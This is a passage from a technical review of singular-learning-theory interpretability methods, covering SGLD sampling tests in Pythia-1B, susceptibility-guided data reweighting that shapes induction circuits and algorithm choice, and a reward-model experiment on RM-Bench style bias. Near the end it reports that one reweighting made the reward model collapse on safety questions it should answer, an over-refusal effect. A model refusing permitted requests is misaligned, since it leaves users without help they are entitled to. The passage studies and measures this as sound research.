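Susceptibilities and the loss kernel are supposed to describe small changes around a trained network. Ji and colleagues checked whether SGLD makes small changes in Pythia-1B. They ran 160 steps from four checkpoints, sampling either one of five components or the whole model. The table shows the median distance that weights moved, relative to the typical weight in their matrix. A run passed if its final predictions were close to the original ones. The last column gives the whole model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint. This loss was 1.38 before sampling.

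| SGLD settings | Distance moved | Runs that passed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger steps | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Weak preference for low loss | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull to the checkpoint | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

A loss of 10.56 is about what the model would get by guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. The loss of 0.81 is also a problem, because it is lower than the original loss, which means the sampler has in effect trained the model further on the bracket strings. The LLC estimates were then negative in nearly every case, although a true LLC can't be negative.

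Random noise causes most of the movement. With the smaller step size of 0.00001, noise moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04 over 160 steps, about three times the weight's typical size. The standard pull towards the checkpoint (γ = 100) is too weak to prevent this, since it alone would let the weights spread to 1/√100 = 0.1. Keeping the movement to 5 per cent of a typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000.

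At that strength, the preference for low loss has almost no effect, so the samples come from the prior, the distribution set by the pull alone. In the linear case from the previous section, the output covariance is then K/γ. Sampling would give the tangent kernel's eigenvectors, which researchers can compute more accurately from derivatives.

Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to weights that kept the predictions nearly unchanged. With a small spread (r = 0.025), the average loss differed from the Fisher approximation by only 0.04 per cent, so there was almost nothing beyond curvature for sampling to detect.

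These tests used plain SGLD, whereas Gordon and colleagues used a preconditioned version, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so someone would have to measure how far that version moves the weights. Samples that change the predictions can still contain useful information, and removing the preference for low loss did change Gordon and colleagues' clusters. But covariances from such samples would describe a wide range of networks rather than the trained network's response to a small change.

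### Changing the data to change a circuit

Another way to test susceptibilities is to use them to choose training data and see whether the predicted structure forms. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the equation

dμ = χ dh

where dh is a small change in the weight of each training example, χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, and dμ is the predicted change in each component's observable, up to a constant. They choose the change they want and solve for the smallest dh that produces it, using the pseudoinverse of χ.

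In the two-weight network, reweighting the data from A toward B would leave w₁ freer to vary and constrain w₂ more tightly. No reweighting can free both, because w₁ and w₂ always have opposite susceptibilities.

Baker and colleagues had matched the component PC2 to the known induction circuit in the two-layer language model. Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens according to their PC2 scores, multiplying the loss on tokens with strongly negative scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models with each setting.

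With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to repeated text. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or two normally. Removing the tokens also changed the susceptibilities of some other patterns, including numbers and word endings, so the intervention wasn't perfectly selective.

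This is causal evidence that the tokens PC2 picks out affect whether the circuit forms. But those tokens are mostly repeated text, and we would expect a model to need repeated text to learn to continue it. None of the four settings reweights random tokens or tokens chosen by a simple rule, such as whether the same pair appeared earlier. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much the susceptibilities add.

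Wang and Murfet also edited the data by hand. When they shortened runs of spaces to a single space and retrained the model, the group of spacing tokens seen in earlier plots no longer stood out. When they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar group of brackets appeared. Predicting a new group is a stronger test than removing an old one, although this result relies on UMAP plots.

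*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) reports a similar test on models that generate percolation patterns, in which connected sites can form a path across a grid. Susceptibilities suggested that training examples with smaller parameter values would make percolation easier to learn. Retraining with more of these examples sped up learning, and retraining with fewer slowed it.

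### Choosing between two algorithms

The result of Wang and Murfet's other main experiment is harder to explain by the choice of obvious examples. Transformers had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are badly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of parenthesis. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

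Bayesian theory favours the solution with the lower LLC when two solutions have equal loss. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example would affect the LLC of models that had learned each rule. They then created more examples of two kinds, both of which either rule rejects:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. These should raise the LLC of the nesting rule and so favour counting.
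- "Almost equal" strings have two too many parentheses of one kind, and for most of their length more have closed than opened. These should raise the LLC of counting and so favour the nesting rule.

They trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

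Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but the one from the "almost equal" strings happened for a different reason. These strings were expected to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction. A simpler explanation is that these strings break the nesting rule so clearly that they make the rule easier to learn. In the "almost nested" strings, the violation appears only at the very end.

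The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can help find data that changes which algorithm a model learns, but it gives mixed support for the theory of why they can. Retraining shows which data lead a mechanism to form but, unlike removing a mode from a trained network, doesn't show which weights or outputs depend on that mechanism afterwards.

### A reward model with 9 billion weights

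In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give answers people prefer. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by testing whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy set, the incorrect answer is in the Hard set, and the two match in style in the Normal set.

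Wang and colleagues estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect the loss on each set, then reweighted the pairs to improve Hard at the expense of Easy. A more detailed version used separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
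| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17. The model relied less on style, but it wasn't better at choosing between answers written in the same style. Both the targets and these scores come from RM-Bench. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen.

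The version with three targets also caused accuracy to collapse on safety questions that the model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues used the weights to identify a small class of training pairs as the main cause, and confirmed this with an ablation experiment.

This is strong evidence that susceptibilities can predict the effects of training data in a large model. But the experiment's observables are benchmark losses, not the responses of attention heads or other components, so it doesn't test whether a mode found with susceptibilities corresponds to a mechanism inside the network.
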